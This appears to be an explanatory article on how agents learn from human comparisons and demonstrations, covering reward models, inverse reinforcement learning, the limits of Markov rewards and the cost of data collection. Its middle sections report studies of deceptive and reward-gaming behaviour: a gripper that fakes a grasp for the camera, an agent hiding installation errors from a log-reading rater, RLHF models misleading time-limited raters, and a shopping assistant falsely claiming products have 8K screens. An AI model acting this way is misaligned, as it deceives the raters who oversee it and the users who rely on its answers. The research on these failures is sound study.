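# The limits of trajectory comparisons and demonstrations for training agents

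## How agents learn from comparisons and demonstrations

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, observes the result and acts again. It may drive a robot arm, play a video game, click through a web page or write text. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Each action receives a number, called the reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. This requires someone to write the reward as a formula, which nobody can do for many tasks, and a slightly wrong formula can favour behaviour that its writer never wanted. People therefore convey the goal in other ways, usually by comparing recordings of the agent's behaviour and stating which is better, or by performing the task themselves and having the agent copy them.

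### The tray robot

A robot that carries a tray of cups from a kitchen to a table might earn 100 for delivering the tray, lose 0.1 for every step (one small movement) and lose 20 for every cup it spills. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it observes. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. Its horizon, H, is the number of steps, and its return is the sum of the rewards. A careful run that takes 200 steps and spills nothing has a return of 100 − 20 = 80. A hurried run that takes 100 steps and spills one cup has a return of 100 − 10 − 20 = 70. A clip (many papers say "segment") is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the 20 steps in which the robot turns through the kitchen door.

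The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) shrinks later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up. The tray example leaves out discounting.

The three numbers represent what the owner of the cups wants. In a real project nobody has written them down, so the training method has to infer them, or learn behaviour that suits them, from human input.

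### Learning from comparisons

Training from comparisons runs in a loop:

1. The robot acts under its current policy, which at the start is random, and software cuts clips from the resulting trajectories.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A learning algorithm fits a reward model, a function that scores each step, to all the comparisons so far.
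4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that it collects more of the predicted reward. The new policy produces new clips, and the loop starts again.

The third stage needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. For two runs A and B with returns R(A) and R(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

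$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)/\beta}}{e^{R(A)/\beta} + e^{R(B)/\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))/\beta}}$$

where β is a scale that sets how noisy the choices are. With β = 10, the careful run (80) and the hurried run (70) differ by one unit of scale, and the chance that a person picks the careful run is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A gap of 20 would raise it to 88%. At β = 1 the original gap of 10 would make the choice all but certain, and at β = 100 it would leave it close to a coin toss. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, since the gap in points between two players gives the odds that one beats the other.

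Training uses the formula in reverse. The returns are unknown and the choices are known, so the algorithm looks for step scores that make the recorded choices likely. It lowers the loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \left[\mu_A \log \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log \hat P(B \succ A)\right]$$

in which μ puts all its weight on the clip that the person chose, or half on each for a tie. Suppose the reward model currently scores the two tray runs at 80 and 70. If the person chose the careful run, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the person chose the hurried one, it adds 1.31, and training pushes the scores the other way.

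Fitting a reward model to comparisons this way relies on two assumptions. The first is that a trajectory's value is the sum of the rewards at its steps, so a cup spilled at the kitchen door counts exactly as much as one spilled at the table. The second is that people choose between trajectories by comparing these sums, with some random noise. Under the tray rewards, a rater would have to treat one spilled cup as exactly as bad as 200 extra steps. There is evidence that people do not choose by summed reward, and any error this causes carries over into the fitted reward model.

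### The 2017 experiments

Two groups independently introduced the idea of learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the idea the form now in use. Some earlier systems had asked people to compare whole trajectories in small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano's team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people clips of one to two seconds and used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model.

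"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained agents on comparisons alone, in tasks with a known reward that was hidden from the agent, and then scored them on that reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task brought the agent close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. The agent learned a good deal on most of them but failed to clear the first level of Qbert. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, where raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car. Contractors needed three to five seconds for an average comparison, so each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The human results on the robot tasks come from a single run each, and an author supplied the comparisons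 for two of the eight, so small differences between tasks mean little.

The backflip task had no true reward to hide from the agent. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, without demonstrations. The judging took less than an hour. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience during that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and found the resulting flip much less elegant. However, they supplied the comparisons and judged the elegance themselves.

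Christiano and colleagues found that single frames worked much worse than clips and would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, so they tried to use the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to the clip. To allow for carelessness, they also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% in the tray example to 71% and caps the prediction at 95%, however large the gap in return.

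The team had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the goal, because the agent later reached situations that no rater had judged. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies went on without end. The team also tried choosing which clips to ask about by training three reward models in parallel and selecting the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This helped less reliably, and on some tasks it did worse than picking clips at random.

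### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person, or another expert, doing the task. Behaviour cloning treats it as a set of worked answers. Someone steers the tray robot to the table a few dozen times, each recorded step yields a situation s and the action a that the person took in it, and training makes the policy predict a from s. *Imitation Learning* gives the standard loss. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, writes it as

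$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_k \mid s_k)$$

where N is the number of recorded steps and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. If the person slowed down at the door and the policy gives slowing down a probability of 0.8, that step adds 0.22 to the sum. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30. For continuous actions such as joint positions, engineers often use the squared distance between the predicted and the demonstrated action instead.

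This loss does not include the cups or the table, so training needs no reward and no trial and error. But the policy is trained only on situations that the demonstrator visited, and one small mistake can take the robot outside those situations and lead to more mistakes.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the demonstrator's reward from the demonstrations, then trains a policy on that reward. Gammelli and colleagues contrast this with behavioral cloning, using the example of a driver who wants to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy copies the driver's right turn at a particular junction but has no example to follow at junctions the driver never reached. An inferred reward can capture the driver's preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which also applies in the rest of the city.

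In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features. For the tray, these might be deliveries, steps and spilled cups, with true weights of 100, −0.1 and −20 that the algorithm has to find. It starts from a guess, then alternates between adjusting the weights to explain the demonstrations better and training a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the adjusted weights. At a minimum, no policy should earn more than the demonstrator's. Many useless weights meet this requirement, including all zeros, under which every policy earns nothing. Practical algorithms therefore add another criterion. Some look for weights under which the demonstrator outscores other policies by a wide margin, and others choose the reward that fits the recordings with the fewest added assumptions.

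A third approach, apprenticeship learning, tries to match the demonstrator's feature averages instead of finding the true weights. If a robot on average delivers as often, takes as many steps and spills as many cups as the demonstrator, it will earn the same return whatever the owner's weights are. If the weights are rescaled to a vector of length at most 1 and the two sets of feature averages are a distance ε apart, the returns differ by at most ε.

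### Present uses

In robotics, demonstrations remain a main way to turn a general pretrained model into a policy for a particular machine and job. According to *Physical AI* (2026), success depends first on whether the recordings cover the complete task. Collections of demonstrations have grown very large. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released 3,553 hours of people remotely steering two-armed robots, in 134,806 episodes over 195 tasks. Policies trained on this data by behaviour cloning can fold boxes and pull credit cards out of wallets. But large datasets have not made policies reliable on every task. When the team compared network designs using an internal collection of 7,000 hours, the design that performed best on average completed 73.5% of attempts at throwing bottles into a bin and 2% of attempts at turning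 mugs the right way up.

Robotics also uses comparisons, though people don't always make them. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, partly by having it predict which of two videos shows the task done better. They built the pairs without further human labelling by ranking a successful demonstration above a failed attempt, a video that matches the instruction above one that does not, and a video running forwards above the same video rewound.

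Computer-use agents operate a desktop or a browser through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), many are trained first by behaviour cloning on human demonstrations or scripted runs, then by reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning is coming to rely less on human recordings. *Fara-1.5* (2026) calls them expensive and slow to collect and describes a pipeline that generates demonstrations automatically. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2026) still used human demonstrations, but only 312 trajectories, and had a language model add alternative actions to them. For reinforcement learning, *CUA-Master* (2026) takes its rewards from programs that check whether the task succeeded, with no manual reward annotation.

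The *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) reports that further training on AgentNet, the largest public set of human computer-use recordings with 22,500 trajectories, cut one model's success rate on the OSWorld benchmark from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. Training the same model on data from 93,000 synthetic trajectories raised it to 45.0%. The two sets also differ in size, and the report introduces the synthetic one, so these results do not settle whether the recordings' human origin caused the drop. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses AgentNet for a different purpose, including 22,625 of its tasks in the training data for a model that judges whether an agent completed its task.

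Language model training relies more on comparisons than on demonstrations. A rater picks between two answers to the same request, so the comparison is between whole texts rather than clips. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024, revised 2025), Metz, Lindner and colleagues observe that pairwise choices have become so common that many people treat "human feedback" and "human preferences" as synonyms. They regard the format as a very limited way for people to express themselves. Demonstrations are used again when a language model has to act over many steps. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) begins with behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations, because reinforcement learning from scratch often needs too many attempts.

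### Four complaints

Some behaviours are hard to teach through demonstrations, comparisons, or both. People can't easily demonstrate how to move a body that has many joints and looks nothing like a human's, which is partly why Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons. Comparisons require a rater who can see what matters. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

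The second complaint is cost, especially for long tasks. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges of computer-use agents, professional annotators designed and recorded 850 trajectories. The vendor reported that each took four hours of work, or 3,400 hours in all.

Both signals are also coarse. A choice between the two tray runs gives at most one bit of information about 300 actions, and it does not show when the cup fell. A demonstration records every action but does not show which ones mattered for the result and which were habit.

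Comparisons are also ambiguous. A person who prefers the careful run may want to protect the cups or may just dislike fast robots. Penalties of 20 and 200 per cup rank the two runs in the same order, and so does a reward that ignores the cups and favours slowness. Demonstrations are ambiguous too. Kaufmann and colleagues say that one of the main weaknesses of inverse reinforcement learning is that it is generally impossible to robustly identify a reward from demonstrations.

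## Deciding whether a behaviour can be shown or judged at all

Some projects are bound to fail before anyone collects data, because the behaviour can't be demonstrated or judged. If nobody can do the task, there is nothing to record. If raters can't tell a good attempt from a bad one, their comparisons train the agent towards whatever they mistake for a good one. Some goals concern how an agent behaves over hundreds of runs, so a rater can compare two runs carefully and honestly and still give no information about the goal. Showing a few trial recordings to a few raters will often expose the first two problems. Finding the third requires some thought about what a single run can reveal about the goal.

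### Can a person perform the task?

A demonstration has to come from someone who can do the task with the agent's body, or whose own movements can be translated into the agent's. Roboticists call the problem of finding this translation the correspondence problem. The problem is mild for the tray robot, because a person can steer it with a joystick. It is harder for a six-legged robot with three joints per leg, which needs 18 joint positions at every step. An operator has only two hands to supply them, and nothing in human walking corresponds to the middle pair of legs. A robot with four arms raises the same difficulty. In a swarm of 50 drones, one pilot can fly only one drone, and a recording of 50 pilots would mostly show them trying to avoid collisions.

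Human reaction time limits demonstrations even when the demonstrator's body matches the robot's. People need roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see. A robot that corrects its balance 100 times a second makes 25 corrections in that time. A person's demonstration therefore contains late corrections, and behaviour cloning copies the delay. Slowing down a simulator helps, but a real robot's fall can't be slowed down.

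When people cannot demonstrate a robot's low-level controls, they can sometimes demonstrate a higher-level action instead. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that learned to follow a forest trail from a hiker's recordings. The hiker walked the trail wearing cameras, and a network learned to predict the walking direction from each image. The quadrotor could use these predictions because the direction of a trail is the same for a walker and an aircraft. The recordings contained no information about controlling rotors, so the quadrotor could learn from them where to go but not how to stay in the air. An operator could use the same approach to show a six-legged robot where to walk and leave control of its joints to other software.

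Some tasks, such as the simulated backflip, are beyond human skill to demonstrate, but people may still be able to judge them. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a sports coach, who usually can't match the athlete but can still give useful feedback. Demonstrations can also hold back an agent that could surpass its teachers. An agent that learned Go from scratch outperformed an earlier one that had begun by imitating expert players. However, the two agents also differed in other ways, and most tasks, unlike Go, have no rules that decide who won.

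### Can a person see what matters?

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the gripper's false grasp fooled raters because they watched flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene. The paper classes such missing information as a tractable problem, one that better methods could address without abandoning human feedback. A second camera angle might have been enough to reveal the false grasp.

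Casper and colleagues say that some tasks are hard to judge even with full information, and they call this limitation fundamental. In one study they cite, people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. A team can easily fix a missing log or camera angle, but extra footage does little for raters who can't judge what they already see.

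Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed standard training when raters see only part of a run. In their model, the rater estimates a run's return by averaging over everything that could have produced the visible part, weighted by how likely each possibility seems, and prefers the run with the higher estimate. The learning algorithm assumes that the rater saw everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good each run looks rather than how good it is. Reinforcement learning then produces runs that look good.

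In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs them. The rater reads only the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages. Suppose the rater would dislike this enough to take off one more point for a hidden failure. A successful installation always leaves a message in the log, so a log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure.

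Suppose first that the CUDA installation works half the time. An agent that logs its errors ends with 11 or −4, an average of 3.5. An agent that hides them ends with 11 or −5, an average of 3. But a rater who sees a silent log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5), and so values the log at −2. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5, the average of 11 and −2, and training selects it because 4.5 is more than the 3.5 for logging them.

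Now suppose that the installation works only 10% of the time, and that the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which has a value of 1, but the suspicious rater estimates that value at −4.4. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation in plain view, at an average value of −2.5, just to show that it is not hiding a failure.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% success | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 10% success |
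|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Lang and colleagues describe two failures. In deceptive inflation, the policy scores better by making raters overestimate it. In overjustification, the policy gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. The researchers prove that if raters always see the same thing when the same events occur, a policy that is rated best but is not truly best must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly best policy that is not rated best.

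Making raters more suspicious doesn't reliably solve the problem. With these numbers, hiding errors stops benefiting the agent once the rater thinks concealment is more than 83% likely. But where the installation usually fails, the same level of suspicion leads the agent to make pointless attempts. Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning algorithm what the rater could see and believe. In four small tests with a simulated rater, this found the best policy three times, while ordinary training failed every time, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The method requires knowing what raters believe about events they didn't see, and nobody knows that for a log of several thousand lines. Recording errors somewhere the agent can't suppress them is usually easier.

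### Convincing answers and hurried raters

Raters can also miss things they are shown. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human raters and language models of about 7 billion parameters. The raters had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) barely changed the share of outputs that were correct, but it raised the share that raters approved by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs.

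Raters also became worse at catching errors. Wen and colleagues looked at reading questions and programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, and counted how often raters accepted the wrong output. On the reading questions, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The programs written after training were harder to read, so raters relied on a few tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed. Laziness doesn't explain the change, because raters used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

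In the programming experiment, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, which agreed fairly well with what its raters approved. The result therefore shows the effect of a check as shallow as a hurried person's, without a learned reward model. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the training signal caused the misleading behaviour. One precaution is to have some outputs judged without a time limit, before and during training, and to check whether approval rises while correctness does not.

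We can infer little about current systems from the percentages in this older result, because the models were small by present standards and the time limits were tight. Where a program can check the outcome, as in many computer-use tasks, developers can reward agents for passing the check instead of relying on a hurried rater, provided the check is more thorough than two easy tests. Advice is harder to check, because its quality depends on what the person does with it later.

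*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by showing the judge the simulated consequences of a conversation before asking for a judgement. Its main test used a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer could not. In ordinary training, the judge rates the conversation as soon as it ends, which rewards the assistant for raising the customer's hopes. One model trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did. In *RLHS* training, a simulator predicts what the customer would buy and whether it would meet the requirement, and the judge sees this before choosing between two conversations. The model trained this way said that no product had an 8K screen.

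The team then tested both models on 200 people. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price. It averaged −0.16 with the ordinary model and 0.43 with the one trained on simulated consequences. The share of buyers who regretted their purchase fell from 64% to 23%, and satisfaction after learning the outcome rose from 2.65 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Satisfaction straight after the conversation was almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

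People supplied these final ratings, but a language model supplied the judgements used in training. The simulator's task was also easy, since it only had to establish whether a product had a listed feature. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because the assistant can't improve the forecast through what it says as long as the conversation stays out of the simulator's input. That is a good reason to expect less flattery, but it doesn't protect against a simulator that consistently overrates a product, since training would still favour recommending that product.

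### Does one run contain the behaviour?

Suppose the tray robot can use two equally good doors, and its owner wants it to use each for half of its deliveries to spread the wear on the floor. Each run goes through one door, and a careful rater who compares a run through the left door with a run through the right will call it a tie. The rater can't tell from any single pair of runs whether the robot splits its trips evenly or uses the left door 99 times in 100, because either robot could produce that pair.

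Training can't recover the even split either. If q is the share of runs through the left door, and the reward model gives the two kinds of run the scores R(left) and R(right), the policy earns on average

$$J(q) = q\,R(\text{left}) + (1-q)\,R(\text{right})$$

An even split between the doors is never the only best policy, however many comparisons the team collects. If the scores differ, the best policy always uses the door with the higher score. If they are equal, every value of q does equally well, including the one that always picks the left door.

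A team could instead show raters batches, say 20 runs from each of two policies, and ask which batch is better. The reward model would then have to score whole batches. The team could also record a full day of 20 deliveries as one trajectory, so that raters can see how the deliveries were split between the doors. This works if the owner is happy with strict alternation, but not for a guard robot whose route should be unpredictable, because one day's record can't show what else the robot might have done.

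Raters can also miss rare accidents. If a policy drops the whole tray once in 1,000 runs, a rater who watches 100 runs has a 90% chance of seeing no drop, and would need to watch about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Even when raters see an accident, comparisons of single runs give almost no evidence of how heavily the owner would penalise it. Suppose a careful policy's runs are worth 80 each, while a hurried policy's are worth 90 but it drops the tray once in 100 runs. The hurried policy averages 88 if the penalty for a drop is 200 and 70 if it is 2,000, so it is the better choice only if the penalty is below 1,000. But raters will choose almost any clean run over a dropped tray in either case, so their choices barely distinguish the two penalties.

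A run that went well can also mislead raters about the policy that training will produce. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that reaches its destination quickly by driving along a cliff edge, and another that takes a longer inland road. A rater who expects flawless driving prefers the first. But if the trained car copies that route imperfectly, it may go over the edge, and the inland road would have been the better choice. In their human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which runs they preferred. Raters therefore need to know roughly how capable the trained agent will be, which the recording doesn't show.

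Attitudes to risk are also hard to see in single runs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a policy that reliably earns 5 and another that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second averages 5.5, but a cautious owner may reasonably prefer the first. Comparisons of single runs only compare 5 with 11 or 5 with 0, and cautious and bold owners answer both in the same way. The difference could show only in how consistently people choose, and only if their hesitation tracks how much each outcome matters to them.

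Some instructions concern what the agent could have done. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. A recording of a robot that never tried to return doesn't show whether it could have done so.

### Tasks that no sum of step rewards can express

A goal can be fully visible in one run and still not fit the usual reward model, called a Markov reward, which scores each step based only on the current situation and action. Suppose the tray robot visits two tables in each run and leaves a cup or a glass at each. The owner wants one cup and one glass, in either order. Any rater can easily judge whether a run meets this goal.

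Let a and b be the scores for leaving a cup and a glass at the first table, and c and d the corresponding scores at the second. The acceptable runs score a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones score a + c and b + d. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of scores can put both acceptable runs above both unacceptable ones.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use an example with this structure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The proofs cover deterministic policies in environments with finitely many situations.

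Such cases are not unusual. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting found some sets that no Markov reward could express. These sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It needs a complete description of the environment, so it is more useful for a small model of the task than for a real kitchen.

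The owner of the cups may not need both orders to score equally well, because a reward that favours a cup first and a glass second produces acceptable behaviour every time. Skalse and Abate agree that for any fixed deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal. But they argue that training on hard tasks rarely finds the optimal policy. The reward therefore also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find, and a reward that puts the best policy first can still rank those wrongly.

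On that stricter standard, Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can combine several goals only as a weighted sum. This rules out many ordinary instructions. An owner might want the fastest robot that spills a cup in at most one run in 50, but a weighted sum always lets enough extra speed make up for more spills. For the same reason, a single Markov reward cannot put safety strictly first, with speed only breaking ties, or judge a policy by its worst result on any goal. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as a limit that every policy already meets.

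A Markov reward often can't express caution about risk either. A cautious owner might value one successful delivery at 5 and two at 8, so a successful second delivery adds 3 if the first succeeded and 5 if it did not. A Markov reward has to give the second delivery the same score in both cases, unless the state includes a record of the first.

That exception suggests fixing the problem by having the reward model read the whole run so far before it scores a step. It can then reward delivering a glass to the second table only if the robot left a cup at the first, and it can give a second delivery a lower reward than the first. The policy may need the same history to act on the reward. When only one or two facts about earlier steps matter, it is simpler to add them to the agent's observations.

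The repair, basing rewards on full histories, requires more data. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are reasonable to learn in general, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. A robot with only two actions can produce more than a million different sequences in 20 steps. A neural network can generalise across similar histories, but it must still learn from the comparisons which past events matter.

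Reading the whole run also leaves several of the earlier problems unsolved. It can't make an even split between the doors the only best policy, because the formula for J(q) already allowed any score for a complete run. It can't capture a limit of one spill in 50 runs either, because that limit applies to the policy's spill rate, which a single run doesn't show. A longer memory also can't supply an error message that the rater never saw. For the spill limit, the owner can state the number directly, measure the rate over a large batch of runs, and use comparisons only for qualities that a single run shows, such as how smoothly the robot moves.

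## Estimating what the data will cost

Once a team knows that people can demonstrate or judge the behaviour, it can estimate how many hours of their work the project will need. Comparing 5,500 pairs of recordings can take one person a day or a year, depending on the length of the recordings. The time needed for demonstrations also varies widely. In two recent collections of computer-use recordings, a task took about six minutes of work in one and four hours in the other.

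For comparisons, a first estimate is

$$\text{hours} = \frac{N \times k \times (v + d)}{3600 \times u}$$

where N is the number of usable comparisons that training needs, k is the number of people who answer each question, v is the viewing time in seconds, d is the time to decide, also in seconds, and u is the share of answers that pass quality checks. For demonstrations, it is

$$\text{hours} = \frac{M \times (p + r)}{u}$$

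where M is the number of usable demonstrations, p is the time in hours to prepare and perform one, r is the time to review it, and u is the share that reviewers keep. Instructions, practice and waiting come on top.

### Comparisons

The 5,500 comparisons of short clips used for each Atari game take about 8 hours at five seconds each, the upper end for Christiano and colleagues' contractors. If the team shows complete 10-minute runs instead, watching a pair takes 20 minutes, and watching 5,500 pairs takes about 1,830 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, not counting the time spent deciding. If three people answer each question and the team discards a tenth of the answers, the total rises to about 6,100 hours.

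Ten minutes is a realistic length for a computer-use task. The 850 recordings in *AgentHorizon* average nearly 12 minutes. Half of the benchmark's items have 121 steps or more, and the longest has 358. Raters can save time by playing both recordings at once or speeding them up. Playing them at four times normal speed cuts the 1,830 hours to about 460, but raters are more likely to miss a cup falling or an agent picking the wrong file as the speed increases.

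Text takes longer to judge than clips of a second or two. In *PersonaJudge* (2026), a study of how individual people judge conversations with an AI model, 21 people each judged 100 conversations for harmlessness and 100 for helpfulness. A verdict took 56 or 57 seconds on average. When they also explained their reasoning aloud, the total rose to between five and a half and six minutes. The verdict timings leave out pauses longer than 30 seconds, so a payroll budget has to include extra time for breaks.

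| What the rater does | Time per answer | Time for 5,500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two short clips | 5 seconds | 8 hours |
| Judges a conversation | 57 seconds | 87 hours |
| Judges a conversation and explains why | 5.5 to 6.1 minutes | 508 to 557 hours |
| Watches two 10-minute runs in full | 20 minutes | 1,833 hours |

Paying raters to wait can cost more than paying them to judge clips, because they have nothing to do while the agent trains between rounds of questions. In *RIME* (2024), a study of training with unreliable answers, labelling clips of the simulated Hopper robot took about 5 minutes, but each rater had to be available for about 20. A team can avoid paying for idle time by giving raters several projects at once. It could also collect every comparison before training starts, but Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model then captured only part of the goal.

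Raters also need time to prepare. Study sessions for *FARPLS* (2024), a system that helps people compare robot videos, lasted 90 to 120 minutes, including time to learn the task and load the videos. For *Uni-RLHF* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues hired about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They collected 2,000 comparisons of two- to four-second clips for most tasks, and asked raters of Atari games to play each game for at least ten minutes first. If ten raters split the comparisons for one game, they spend at least 100 minutes playing in total, compared with 133 minutes watching all 2,000 pairs of two-second clips, one clip at a time.

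Preparation of this kind can produce enough extra usable answers to cover its cost. On one driving task, Yuan and colleagues compared crowd workers' labels with their own. Accuracy rose when workers saw five worked examples, and rose again, to 98% agreement with the experts, when the team also discarded work that failed a check against expert answers. The formula divides by u because the discarded work still has to be paid for.

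### Computer-use demonstrations

*AgentHorizon* gives an unusually complete account of what it takes to make long recordings. To test whether judges can tell a success from a near miss, its annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out each instruction. A recording matched with its own instruction is a candidate for a correct example, and a recording matched with the other instruction in the pair is an incorrect example. The 850 recordings contain 166 hours of video.

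The company that employed the annotators reported these hours:

| Stage | Hours per recording | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and recording the task | 4.00 | 3,400 |
| First review | 1.70 | 1,445 |
| Review of the incorrect examples | 0.25 | 212.5 |
| Second review | 1.20 | 1,020 |
| All stages | 7.15 | 6,077.5 |

Each hour of finished video took about 37 hours of work. The original estimate for the whole project was 1,960 hours, less than a third of the final total. Designing and recording alone took 3,400 hours, so the additional rounds of review cited in the benchmark's paper explain only part of the overrun. A team planning a similar collection would benefit from timing the first 20 recordings before signing a contract for the rest.

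Reviewers kept 523 of the 850 candidates for correct examples. Of the 462 that went to arbitration, they kept 135, and the project excluded the other 327 because reviewers could not resolve their concerns. Some of those 327 recordings may have been correct, since a benchmark has good reason to drop doubtful cases, where a wrong label would penalise a judge that gave the right answer. Careful readers can also disagree about what an instruction requires. In one recording that stayed in the benchmark, a copy of a code repository seemed to be in a different folder from the one named in the instruction. One AI judge called this a failure, while another considered the task done, which matched the official label. The project did not measure how often independent reviewers agree, so nobody knows how many of the 327 a second team would have kept.

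Without the review of incorrect examples, the work comes to 6.9 hours per usable recording if all 850 are counted and 11.2 hours if only the 523 are. A team collecting demonstrations for training would probably fall in between, since it can tolerate some doubtful recordings. The incorrect examples took much less time to check. Reviewers needed about 15 minutes each to confirm that a recording failed the swapped instruction, and they kept all 850.

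*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper collection, AgentNet, the large public set of computer-use recordings mentioned earlier. The 634 contributors ran recording software in the background on their own computers while they worked. Collecting about 22,000 tasks took six months and cost about $20,000. At roughly ten tasks an hour, that implies about 2,200 hours of work at $9 an hour, or 91 cents per task. The true cost may be higher, because the company Moonshot AI annotated about 5,000 of the released recordings and donated them.

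| | *AgentHorizon* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 850 | about 22,000 |
| Typical length | 121 steps (median) | 18.6 steps (mean) |
| Work to make one recording | 4 hours | about 6 minutes |
| Work per step | about 2 minutes | about 20 seconds |

One recording took 40 times as much work in the first project as in the second. Length accounts for a factor of about six. The remaining factor of about six is presumably because matched pairs are hard to design and the first project required greater accuracy, whereas Wang and colleagues accepted recordings that contained mistakes. The two projects may also count steps slightly differently.

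How workers were recruited also affected the cost. Wang and colleagues recruited 294 people through Prolific, a website for hiring study participants, who submitted about four accepted recordings each. At one annotation company, 30 people produced 5,000 recordings, or about 167 each. Every newcomer has to learn the software and the rules, so a team that relies on casual workers pays for far more instruction per recording.

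When Wang and colleagues trained a model directly on the recorded actions, it succeeded on only 4.4% of tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. They therefore used a language model to write out the reasoning behind each step, at about 60 cents per task. This processing added about $12,000, bringing the total cost to about $32,000.

### Automatic judges as reviewers

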